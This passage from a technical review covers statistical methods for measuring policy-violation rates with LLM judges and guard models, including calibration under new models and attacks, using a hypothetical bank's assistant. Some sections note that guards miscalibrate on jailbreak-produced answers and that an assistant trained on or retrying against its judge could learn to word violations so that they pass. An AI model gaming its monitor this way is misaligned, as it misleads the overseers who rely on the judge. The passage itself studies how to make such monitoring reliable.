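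Published corrections for classifier error often rely on few known negatives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to find pairs of similar peer-review comments and tested it on 94 dissimilar pairs, three of which it wrongly labeled similar. The paper sets the corrected estimate to zero whenever the classifier's positive rate is below 3.2%, the false positive rate measured in that test. But three errors in 94 are compatible with a true false positive rate from about 0.7% to 9%.

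Caldwell and colleagues ran into this limit with one of their eight models. The judge flagged 9.3% of that model's runs, slightly less than the estimated false positive rate of 9.5%, so the correction removed all 16 flags. They report the uncorrected figures as their main result and treat the corrected ones as a check. A correction also can't help if the judge flags nothing, as happened on one set of defects in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

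Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, before trusting a correction. The variance of the Rogan–Gladen estimate grows as $1/J^2$, and reusing one correction for several generator models can add bias. A high J doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate when violations are rare. The bank's judge has a J of 0.88, but its estimate is still fragile because false flags outnumber correct ones by more than four to one.

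### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, starts from the judge's flag rate on all answers and subtracts its average error on a labelled random sample. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A later version, PPI++, starts from the human labels:

$$\hat\pi=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(q_{\text{unlabelled}}-q_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of labelled answers that are violations, and the bracket is the difference between the flag rates in the two groups. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge. PPI++ uses the $\lambda$ that minimizes the variance of the estimate.

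Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give variance formulas for these methods. Suppose the bank has 500 randomly chosen answers with human labels and 10,000 others with only the judge's verdicts. The formulas give these approximate 95% margins around the true 0.5%:

| Method | Margin in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±0.62 |
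| Rogan–Gladen | ±1.45 |
| PPI | ±1.28 |
| PPI++ | ±0.57 |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI both give worse estimates than using the human labels alone. PPI counts each of the judge's flags as a full violation, although fewer than one in five is real. PPI++ gives each flag a weight of about 0.18, which improves the estimate's precision as much as 90 extra human labels would.

Even these margins are optimistic, because they rely on a normal approximation that works poorly when violations are so rare. A random sample of 500 answers contains 2.5 violations on average, and 8% of such samples contain none. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) found that intervals from model-assisted sampling contained the true value far too rarely on a dataset of rare events. Small samples can also make intervals unreliable when events aren't rare. In simulations for *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals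 based on 20 labels and an isotonic correction contained the true value only 81–87% of the time.

The published comparisons are more favourable to the judge because they use base rates closer to one half. Chen and colleagues simulated base rates from 10% to 90%, with sensitivity and specificity between 60% and 80%. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. When both were 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

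They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models, using human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The average width of the 90% intervals was 0.27–0.30 for PPI++, 0.35–0.44 for PPI and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen, whose intervals covered most of the possible range.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) defend Rogan–Gladen in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged cases and 200 labels, ordinary intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. Their main argument is that Rogan–Gladen still works when the calibration set has a different base rate from the judged cases. If half of the bank's labelled answers were violations, the judge would flag 46% of them instead of 50%, and PPI would add those four points to the 2.44%, giving an estimate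 of 6.44% instead of 0.5%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.5%, provided that sensitivity and specificity were the same in both groups.

The choice therefore depends mostly on how the bank picked its labelled answers. PPI++ suits a random sample, while Rogan–Gladen can use an enriched sample but gives wide intervals. If the bank knows each answer's chance of selection, it can weight the answers and use either method.

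Lee and colleagues also give a condition under which a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. When sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, the condition holds only for base rates between about 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough to meet it at any base rate.

Shen and colleagues get modest improvements by estimating the base rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that is plausible given the human labels. On toxicity and safety data, this cut mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. Applying the method separately to different levels of judge confidence cut the error by up to about 30% when labels were scarce.

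*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method for computing intervals that remain valid however often one checks them as labels arrive. On a set of news headlines, 55% of them misinformation, the method needed 616 human labels to reach an interval width of 10 percentage points, while the best alternative needed 742. An interval that wide would be useless to the bank, which would need about 19,000 random human labels to measure its 0.5% rate to within 0.1 percentage points.

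### Pinterest's daily measurement

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content that breaks a given policy.

Existing safety models first give each item a risk score $s$. The system then draws items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by $s+\epsilon$, where the small constant $\epsilon$ gives every viewed item some chance of selection. The estimate divides each item's views by its selection probability. The views cancel, which leaves

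$$\hat\pi=\frac{\sum_i Y_i/(s_i+\epsilon)}{\sum_i 1/(s_i+\epsilon)}$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A risky item is more likely to enter the sample but counts for less, so poor risk scores widen the interval without biasing the estimate.

In a simulation with a 0.5% base rate and 10,000 draws, using risk scores to choose the sample raised its share of violations from 0.5% to 1.9% and made the interval 46% narrower. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which relies on them more heavily, brought the share to 20% but made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain scores, because a few low-risk items with huge weights dominated the estimate. In production, risk scores multiplied the share of violations by 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 in three policy areas.

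At Pinterest, a language model labels the sampled items using a policy prompt that experts have reviewed. Before launching a measurement, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority verdict of three people, and afterwards it sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. On expert-labelled test sets for two policies, the majority vote of three models had F1 scores 1.8 and 0.6 points below those of a single trained reviewer. Single models varied more. On one policy, Claude Opus 4.6's recall was 14 points below the reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above it.

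Dobi and colleagues' error analysis starts from the same equation as Rogan–Gladen. The relative error in the measured rate is

$$\frac{q-\pi}{\pi}=\frac{f}{\pi}-(1-r+f)$$

With a base rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 90%, the measured rate is 90% too high. Missed violations can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but false positives can raise it by more than that. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts to reduce false positives, and experts check suspicious rises before accepting them as real. They usually find that false positives are borderline content rather than harmless posts.

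Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. At the bank, the false positive rate is 82% of the measured rate. To stay within Pinterest's limit at a base rate of 0.5%, the judge would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%.

Pinterest keeps its absolute violation rates and the models' error rates on each policy confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the measured prevalence consists of false flags. The paper also gives no calibration results for the confidence the models return with each label.

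### How many labels it takes to find violations

Suppose the bank wants 100 real violations for its calibration set. The table shows how many answers people would have to label on average to find them, if Pinterest's gains carried over to a base rate of 0.5%.

| How the bank chooses answers | Share that are violations | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.5% | 20,000 |
| By risk score, as in Pinterest's simulation | 1.9% | about 5,300 |
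| By risk score, with Pinterest's smallest production gain | 3.0% | about 3,300 |
| By risk score, with its largest production gain | 5.7% | about 1,750 |
| Only answers that the judge flagged | 18% | about 540 |

Labelling only the flagged answers takes the least work, but it doesn't show how many violations the judge misses. With 1,000 labels, the bank would do better to check all 244 flagged answers and 756 random unflagged ones. It would find 45 violations among the flagged answers and, about two times in three, none among the unflagged ones. Finding none would still be compatible with up to about 39 missed violations, which would put the base rate between 0.45% and 0.84%. Labelling 1,000 randomly chosen answers instead would typically find five violations and put the base rate between 0.16% and 1.2%.

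The judge's sensitivity would remain uncertain, since it would be 54% rather than 90% if the judge had missed 39 violations. Sampling higher-scoring unflagged answers more heavily would find missed violations faster if the judge gave those violations higher scores than compliant answers. The bank's judge gives 0.01 to every answer it doesn't flag, so the bank would need risk scores from another model.

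## Tests of calibration on new models, attacks and policies

The bank's labelled replies all came from one version of its assistant, and one judge model scored them under one wording of the rule. If the bank moves the assistant to a newer model, the judge will still score some replies 0.9, but those replies may break the rule less often than before.

### What can change after calibration

By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply with score $s$ breaks the rule are

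$$\frac{P(\text{violation}\mid s)}{P(\text{compliant}\mid s)}=\frac{P(s\mid\text{violation})}{P(s\mid\text{compliant})}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the base rate. If only the base rate changes, the bank can apply Elkan's correction once it has estimated the new rate. The other factor compares how often violations and compliant replies get that score. If it changes, the score has a different meaning, and the bank can't work out the new meaning from old labels alone.

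| What changes | Example at the bank | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Violations double but look the same as before | Correct the probabilities for the new rate |
| Kind of case | More customers ask about pensions | Give labelled pension cases more weight, if there are enough of them |
| Generator's style | The new model hints at products instead of naming them | Label some of the new model's replies |
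| Rule | The bank also bans quoting past returns | Relabel the affected replies, rescore all of them under the new rule and refit |
| Judge | The provider replaces the judge model | Run the new judge on the old labelled replies and refit |

The last change needs no new human labels, because the old ones are still correct. Several changes can happen together. For example, a new assistant model will probably bring a different base rate and a different style, and style alone can change a score. *Guarding the Meaning* found that guard models scored paraphrases of the same answer differently, and that smaller models were less consistent.

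### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

Liu and colleagues did the first broad study of these problems in 2024, testing nine guard models on twelve public datasets. On ordinary material, the guards' average ECE ranged from 0.14 to 0.29 for prompts and 0.11 to 0.28 for responses. Six of the nine tended to be overconfident.

Calibration also depended on which model wrote the response. Llama-Guard's ECE was 0.105 on answers from Llama 2 but 0.494 on answers from Solar. Meta trained Llama-Guard on answers from its own Llama models, which may be part of the reason.

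This was the widest gap for any guard, but there were only 33 to 69 answers per generator. Even a perfectly calibrated guard with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 would have an ECE of about 0.12 on 45 answers by chance. A gap of 0.39 is too large to be explained by chance alone, but many of the smaller differences between generators may be noise.

On GPT-4's answers to the same kind of adversarial prompts, all nine guards had an ECE of zero. The attacks had failed, and GPT-4's clear refusals were easy to classify. If the bank switches to a safer assistant, its judge's ECE may therefore improve without the judge getting any better at classifying difficult replies.

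Attacks, which disguise harmful requests to get past a model's safeguards, seemed to worsen calibration most when guards classified the prompt alone. The six guards that can classify prompts had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.51 on adversarial prompts, compared with 0.21 on the ordinary datasets. Their average was also high, at 0.37, on plainly worded harmful prompts from the same benchmark, so much of the increase probably came from the mix of cases. Compared with the plainly worded prompts, the disguised ones sharply raised the ECE of three guards and left that of the other three about the same or lower. When guards classified responses, the average ECE of all nine was 0.20 under attack and 0.21 otherwise.

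A guard meant to classify the response may still be influenced by the prompt. Liu and colleagues gave three versions of Llama-Guard blank responses, which can't be harmful. The average probability of "safe" was about 63% after safe prompts but only 16–29% after unsafe ones. At the bank, a judge like this would flag more replies if customers started asking more pointed questions, even if the assistant answered them properly.

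Temperature scaling worked better when the temperature was fitted to labelled cases from the dataset being tested. On one set of prompts, fitting to 100 such cases reduced Llama-Guard's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.286 to 0.199, while a temperature fitted to a different dataset reduced it only to 0.260. On responses, a temperature fitted to a different dataset raised Llama-Guard 3's ECE from 0.111 to 0.130, while one fitted to labels from the matching dataset lowered it to 0.086.

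### Later guards on new formats and policies

Some later guards are much better calibrated on familiar material. *UniGuard* reports an ECE of 0.02 to 0.09 for the smallest Qwen3Guard model on eight tests with ordinary prompts and responses. But newer versions aren't always better calibrated. Lek and colleagues found a higher average ECE for Llama-Guard 4 (0.127) than for Llama-Guard 3 (0.095).

The same small Qwen3Guard did badly in three *UniGuard* tests where the format or the policy was new. ATBench contains records of AI agents using tools, and the other two tests supply a policy along with the behaviour to be judged. Each cell gives F1, then ECE.

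| Guard | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 9.8 / 0.49 | 4.3 / 0.41 | 56.7 / 0.40 |
| PolicyGuard 4B | 7.1 / 0.45 | 87.6 / 0.15 | 72.0 / 0.08 |
| UniGuard 0.6B | 66.4 / 0.08 | 64.8 / 0.10 | 74.9 / 0.06 |
| UniGuard without calibration training | 66.0 / 0.26 | 66.8 / 0.38 | 74.8 / 0.25 |
| UniGuard with temperature scaling instead | 65.9 / 0.22 | 64.7 / 0.21 | 74.8 / 0.12 |

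PolicyGuard, a model trained to detect policy violations, was reasonably calibrated on both policy tests but not on the agent records. Every existing public guard in the comparison had an ECE above 0.30 on at least one of the three tests.

To build UniGuard, the researchers wrote each of 1,000 safety cases in several formats, including a conversation and an agent's record. They trained the small Qwen3Guard to treat all versions of a case alike. Its target confidence on one version was the average probability it gave to the correct label on the others. If those probabilities were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the target was 0.7. The training penalized overconfidence more than underconfidence.

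When the model could refer doubtful cases, it decided 73–78% of cases with this calibration training and 34–42% without it. The version without it had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, so some of the extra coverage came with lower accuracy. The training cases were also synthetic. GPT-5.2 matched UniGuard on the agent records and clearly beat it on PolicyGuardBench (F1 of 81.8), but its API didn't return the probabilities needed to compute an ECE. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well a frontier judge's confidence stays calibrated under a new policy.

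A change can severely worsen calibration without affecting the ranking much. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained separate models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct. On 13 datasets kept out of training, the best average ECE was 0.206, but AUROC stayed high. In that situation, the bank could recalibrate the probabilities with a modest number of new labels.

Thresholds need the same check. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which studies detectors of attacks on chatbots, warns that a threshold chosen for a low false positive rate on curated harmless prompts may give a very different rate on real conversations.

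### Answers produced by attacks

Ranking also failed in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). People labelled 6,642 answers from four open models to harmful requests, which were made either directly or with one of four attack methods. Four judges then classified a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. Their average accuracy was in the 50–60% range, compared with 50% for guessing.

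One judge's AUROC on answers from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks, so changing its threshold would not have helped much. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the answers. Another judge correctly judged 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

These figures exaggerate how often judges fail in ordinary use, because people labelled only answers that a fifth judge had already flagged. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 answers, half of them wrongly, and correctly clears the other 900. It is right 95% of the time overall but only 50% of the time on the answers it flagged. In the study, just 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers, or 22%, were harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless the wrong way round.)

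The selection may also explain why Liu and colleagues found no such collapse on responses to attacks. No judge had filtered the answers they used, which came from a dataset used to build one of their guards.

An attack that makes many attempts can exploit a judge's errors even if nobody designed it to. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless answers, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless answers. An evaluation that counts any flag as a successful attack will then report a false success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

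The bank would have the opposite problem if its assistant kept rewriting a reply until the judge passed it. If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and its errors are independent, it has a 34% chance of passing at least one of four replies that all break the rule.

A pooled expected calibration error (ECE) can hide confident misses. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which studies detectors of malicious instructions hidden in text, therefore measures how confident each detector was about the attacks it missed. It tests the detectors on new kinds of attack and keeps each one's threshold fixed.

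### Newer generators and reused labels

Judges can fall behind the models they assess. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges to pick the correct one of two answers to a hard mathematics problem. The training answers came from older, weaker models and the test answers from newer, stronger ones.

Every judge was less accurate on the newer answers. Retraining on newer answers helped in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points, which suggests that the drop wasn't only because stronger models' mistakes are harder to spot. The retrained judges also did about as well on older answers as judges trained on those. The test measured accuracy, so it doesn't show how much calibration suffers.

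If the bank reuses the judge's old error rates for the new assistant to save money on labels, it can overestimate the violation rate. For example, if the judge's sensitivity is still 90% but it now wrongly flags 4% of compliant replies instead of 2%, the Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates turns a true violation rate of 0.5% into an estimate of 2.8%.

Fiedler shows how this can reverse a comparison between two generators. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions from an exam benchmark, and two other models judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's.

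| Estimate of Gemma's lead, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared calibration set | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a set for each generator | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a set for each generator | +14.9 | +13.7 |

Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. With Mistral Large as the judge, Youden's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The correction divides by J, so a low J magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Correcting with the shared set made the raw estimates worse, and the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate sets made the Rogan–Gladen intervals too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead.

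Fiedler recommends reporting J for each generator and the difference between them, but a small difference doesn't make it safe to use the same correction for both. On mathematics questions, the two generators were almost tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. With Mistral Large as the judge, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval from 3.0 to 15.6.

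### A generator that learns from its judge

The generator keeps changing if developers train it on the judge's scores. A bank that trained its assistant to avoid flags might teach it to stop recommending products, or to recommend them in words that the judge does not flag. In the second case, the scores would improve while customers received just as much improper advice.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured calibration during such training, using a judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They calibrated it with Platt scaling on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models, then kept the correction fixed while training a small Qwen model on the judge's scores.

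The FuturixAI judge had an ECE of 0.074 over the 25,600 answers that the Qwen model wrote during training. In a matching run, a judge that used ordinary token probabilities from the same underlying model had an ECE of 0.141. The FuturixAI judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy throughout, so the Qwen model showed no sign of learning to inflate its scores.

The judge became overconfident in a second run, on problems that the Qwen model mostly failed. Its average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. Its AUROC was still 0.89.

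A lower share of correct answers could by itself cause an error of this size. In the calibration set, 36% of answers were correct. Suppose the scores averaged 0.64 on correct answers and 0.20 on wrong ones, or about 0.36 overall. If those two averages held but only 17% of answers were correct, the overall average would fall only to 0.27. In that case, Elkan's correction might be enough. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating with about a hundred labelled hard answers but have not yet tried this.

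They also tested the mathematics correction on other subjects. On instruction following, the subject closest to rule compliance, it lowered the FuturixAI judge's ECE from 0.086 to 0.075 but raised the token-probability judge's from 0.199 to 0.300, so whether a correction carries over can depend on the judge.

The training results come from one run per setting, on problems with checkable answers. The judge was about 15 times as large as the model it was training. A bank's assistant may be much closer to its judge in ability, and so better able to find the judge's weaknesses.

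### The transport test

*Causal Judge Evaluation* proposes a direct check of whether an old calibration still holds. The bank labels a random sample of the new model's answers and subtracts the judge's calibrated probability $p_i$ from each outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The average of these residuals should be close to zero:

$$\bar r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)$$

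Suppose the bank tests two new models with questions written to elicit recommendations. For each model, the judge gives 100 replies a probability of 0.10 and another 100 a probability of 0.60. Compliance officers then label all the replies.

| Calibrated probability | Expected violations | Found with model X | Found with model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.60 | 60 | 78 | 40 |
| All 200 replies | 70 | 100 | 70 |

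For model X, the mean residual is (100 − 70)/200, or 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.21. The old calibration fails, so the bank should refit it. The replies scored 0.60 break the rule 78% of the time, which is above the cut-off of 0.7, so the bank should flag them instead of referring them.

For model Y, the mean residual is zero, so the test passes, although the judge is wrong by 0.20 in both groups and can barely rank the replies. The bank could still report the overall violation rate correctly, but it should not use these probabilities to decide about individual replies. *Causal Judge Evaluation* suggests checking the residuals in ten groups by score, which would reveal errors that cancel out in the overall mean.

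In the paper's benchmark, the calibration passed for a near-copy of the original generator, a stronger model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a model made deliberately unhelpful, with a mean residual of −0.31. All the models answered the same questions, so the failure came from the kind of answers that model gave. GPT-5 supplied the reference labels, so the test measured agreement with GPT-5, not with people.

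The test needs enough violations to work, and 500 ordinary replies would contain only two or three. The bank would do better to label more of the high-scoring replies and weight the residuals to account for each reply's chance of selection.

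## Referring uncertain cases to people with a guaranteed error limit

The bank may want a simpler assurance than calibrated probabilities, such as a guarantee that at most 10% of the verdicts nobody checks are wrong. Selective evaluation provides such a limit. A verdict stands only if the judge's confidence reaches a cut-off, and every other case goes to a person. The bank chooses the cut-off using labelled cases instead of computing it from the costs of error and referral. The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, though scores that rank verdicts poorly lead to more referrals.

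In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) applied this to language models that pick the better of two answers. They counted a disagreement with the human choice as an error, and none of their tests involved rule compliance.

### Testing cut-offs from the strictest down

Let $\lambda$ be the cut-off and $\alpha$ the error limit. The promise is

$$P(\text{verdict matches people}\mid\text{confidence}\ge\lambda)\ge 1-\alpha$$

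and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled cases. With $\delta=0.05$, about one bank in twenty could be unlucky in its labelled cases and end up above the limit.

For each cut-off, the bank counts the accepted cases and the errors among them. It then computes an upper bound, which is the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still occur at least 5% of the time. Suppose the limit is 10% and the bank has 500 randomly chosen labelled replies:

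| Cut-off | Accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% | pass |
| 0.95 | 120 | 5 | 4.2% | 8.6% | pass |
| 0.90 | 200 | 14 | 7.0% | 10.7% | fail |
| 0.80 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 9.5% | not tested |

In fixed-sequence testing, the bank tests the strictest cut-off first, stops at the first failure and keeps the last one that passed, here 0.95. It can't use 0.80, although that cut-off would have passed by itself. If the bank could pick the best of many cut-offs, one of them might pass by luck. With a fixed order, the bank can end up with a cut-off whose true error rate is above 10% only if the first such cut-off passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

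### Simulated annotators and a cascade of judges

Jung and colleagues found that token probability and verbalized confidence both overstated the judge's agreement with people. They replaced both measures with "simulated annotators". The judge is given five examples of one person's past choices before it produces a verdict, and the process is repeated with examples from four other people. The confidence is the average probability of the winning verdict over the five runs.

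On a set of chatbot answers, this method cut ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 for GPT-4-turbo and from 0.374 to 0.075 for Mistral-7B, compared with using token probability. When the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo the same examples with random labels, its ECE rose only to 0.113, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from simulating particular people.

The second part of the method is a cascade. Mistral-7B judges first, GPT-3.5-turbo takes the cases on which Mistral isn't confident enough, and GPT-4-turbo takes what remains. If GPT-4-turbo isn't confident enough either, the system abstains. The method sets each judge's cut-off using the labelled cases that the earlier judges declined, and allots each judge a third of $\delta$. The cascade's error rate is a weighted average of the three judges' error rates, so it can exceed the limit only if at least one of theirs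 does.

Jung and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times with different random sets of 500 labelled cases. They set $\delta=0.1$, so at least 90% of runs should reach the target.

| Task and target agreement | Method | Coverage | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | Trust GPT-4-turbo when its confidence is at least 0.90 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
| Summaries, 90% | Cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% |
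| Chat answers, 85% | Trust GPT-4-turbo when its confidence is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Chat answers, 85% | Cascade | 63.2% | 91.0% |

In the chat test, GPT-4-turbo decided only 17.5% of the accepted cases. Referrals rise quickly as the target gets stricter. The conference submission of *Trust or Escalate* reports that coverage on summaries was 96.0% at a target of 70%, 77.9% at 80% and 28.9% at 95%. The guarantee also held when the labelled chat answers came from different generator models than the test answers, although coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%.

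### How many labelled cases a limit requires

Suppose the judge makes no errors on $n$ accepted cases. If its true error rate were $\alpha$, the chance of such a clean record would be $(1-\alpha)^n$. The bank can claim the limit with 95% confidence once that chance is at most 5%:

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

This gives 29 accepted cases for a 10% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. Every error raises the number:

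| Error limit | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These counts include only accepted cases, so if the judge accepts 60% of replies, getting 299 accepted cases takes about 500 labels. A very strict cut-off may accept fewer than 29 cases, too few to pass a 10% limit even with no errors, so the sequence of cut-offs should start at one that accepts enough cases.

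Labels can't make up for an inaccurate judge. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must refer. If the judge is wrong on a share $\mu$ of all cases and $\mu$ is above the limit, that share is

$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

and a method reaches it only if the confidence score puts errors last. GPT-4 agreed with people on 77.8% of the chat comparisons, so an 85% target would require it to refer at least 8%. The cascade referred 37%. Most of its referrals therefore came from imperfect confidence scores and the safety margin for a small sample.

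### What later work has changed

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that needs fewer labels. The error rate among accepted verdicts stays within the limit on average over possible calibration sets, but it may be higher for a particular set. If $k$ of the accepted calibration cases are errors, the rule requires $(k+1)/\alpha$ accepted cases, where $\alpha$ is the error limit. With no errors, 10 cases are enough for a 10% limit and 100 for a 1% limit. At a 10% limit, coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) ranged from 25% to 98% depending on the judge and the dataset.

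SCOPE's confidence score averages the judge's probabilities over both orders of the two answers. It ranked errors better than simulated annotators did and used two runs instead of five. A compliance judge assesses only one reply, so there are no orders to average over and the bank would need a different score.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* studied verdicts that are right or wrong, rather than preferences. At a 20% error limit, letting one judge search the web before abstaining raised its coverage from 7% to 82% on a set of factual questions. At the bank, the judge might instead fetch the earlier messages or past rulings on similar replies. The method behind the main results searches many pairs of cut-offs without correcting for the number of tests, so only a more cautious variant has the full guarantee.

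The original cascade did worse when Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*. They used four preference datasets and judges such as Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-OSS-120B. With simulated annotators, between 37% and 91% of runs reached an 85% target, compared with the promised 90% of runs. A small network trained to rank verdicts by their chance of agreement raised the range to between 43% and 95%.

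Jin and colleagues blame confidence scores that don't rise steadily with agreement. But Kotte notes that fixed-sequence testing doesn't rely on such a rise. A badly ordered score should make the procedure stop early and refer more cases, but the error limit should still hold. On one dataset, every run that used token probability missed the target while accepting more than half the cases. This suggests that the labelled and test cases differed, or that the runs departed from the fixed order. A bank that uses the method should check it on labelled replies it held back.

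Confidence is also less informative when the judge has many options. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that higher confidence no longer reliably meant better agreement when judges chose among 20 answers. A bank could face this problem if it asked its judge which of 20 rules a reply had broken. The paper's method first makes a shortlist that probably contains the right answer, then accepts a single choice from it or abstains. If each stage has a 10% error limit, the combined guarantee is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% agreement.

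### Sets of possible verdicts

The shortlist comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that return a set of answers. For each labelled case, the bank computes one minus the probability that the judge gave to the correct verdict. It sorts these numbers and, for $n$ cases and an error limit of $\alpha$, takes the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% limit, this is the 90th smallest. If that number is 0.7, every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3 goes into the set. A reply with a 0.1 probability of violation then gets only "compliant", and a reply with a 0.5 probability gets both verdicts.

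*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) accepts the verdict when such a set contains only one and refers the case to a person when it contains both. But the conformal guarantee limits the error rate across all cases together, and a set with both verdicts always includes the right one, so all the errors fall among the accepted verdicts. If 60% of replies get both verdicts and 10% of all sets omit the right one, then 10 of every 40 accepted verdicts, or 25%, are wrong.

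| Method | What it limits | How the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sequence testing | Errors among accepted verdicts | For at least 95% of calibration sets, if $\delta=0.05$ |
| SCOPE | Errors among accepted verdicts | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal sets | Sets that omit the right verdict, among all cases | On average over calibration sets |
| Conformal sets with a limit per class | Sets that omit "violation", among real violations | On average over calibration sets |

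For graded scores, the sets can be too wide to use. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Its sets contained an average of three of the five scores at a 10% error limit and 4.3 at a 5% limit.

### Meeting the limit while missing violations

All these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. The first three in the table are also averages over violations and compliant replies together. If 0.5% of the bank's replies break the rule, a judge that calls every reply compliant is wrong 0.5% of the time, so it meets a 1% error limit with full coverage while missing every violation.

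In general, if conformal sets omit the right verdict in at most a share $\alpha$ of cases and the base rate is $\pi$, the share of violations whose set includes "violation" is only certain to be at least

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\alpha}{\pi}\right)$$

To be sure of covering 90% of violations at a base rate of 0.5%, the bank would need an overall limit of 0.05%. Fixed-sequence testing requires about 6,000 accepted cases without an error to establish a limit that low.

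Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, show this happening with medical data. They applied models trained on one group of lung cancer patients to another group of 123, of whom 28 died within two years. Patients whose set contained only "survives" were released without review, and all others went to a doctor. They used 31 patients to adjust the scores to the new group's death rate, 31 to set the conformal threshold and 61 to test the result, and repeated this over 200 random splits.

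| Rule, with the clinical model and a 10% limit | Patients reviewed | Deaths released without review |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold, scores not adjusted | 100% | 0% |
| One threshold, scores adjusted for the new death rate | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate threshold for each outcome | 95.6% | 1.7% |

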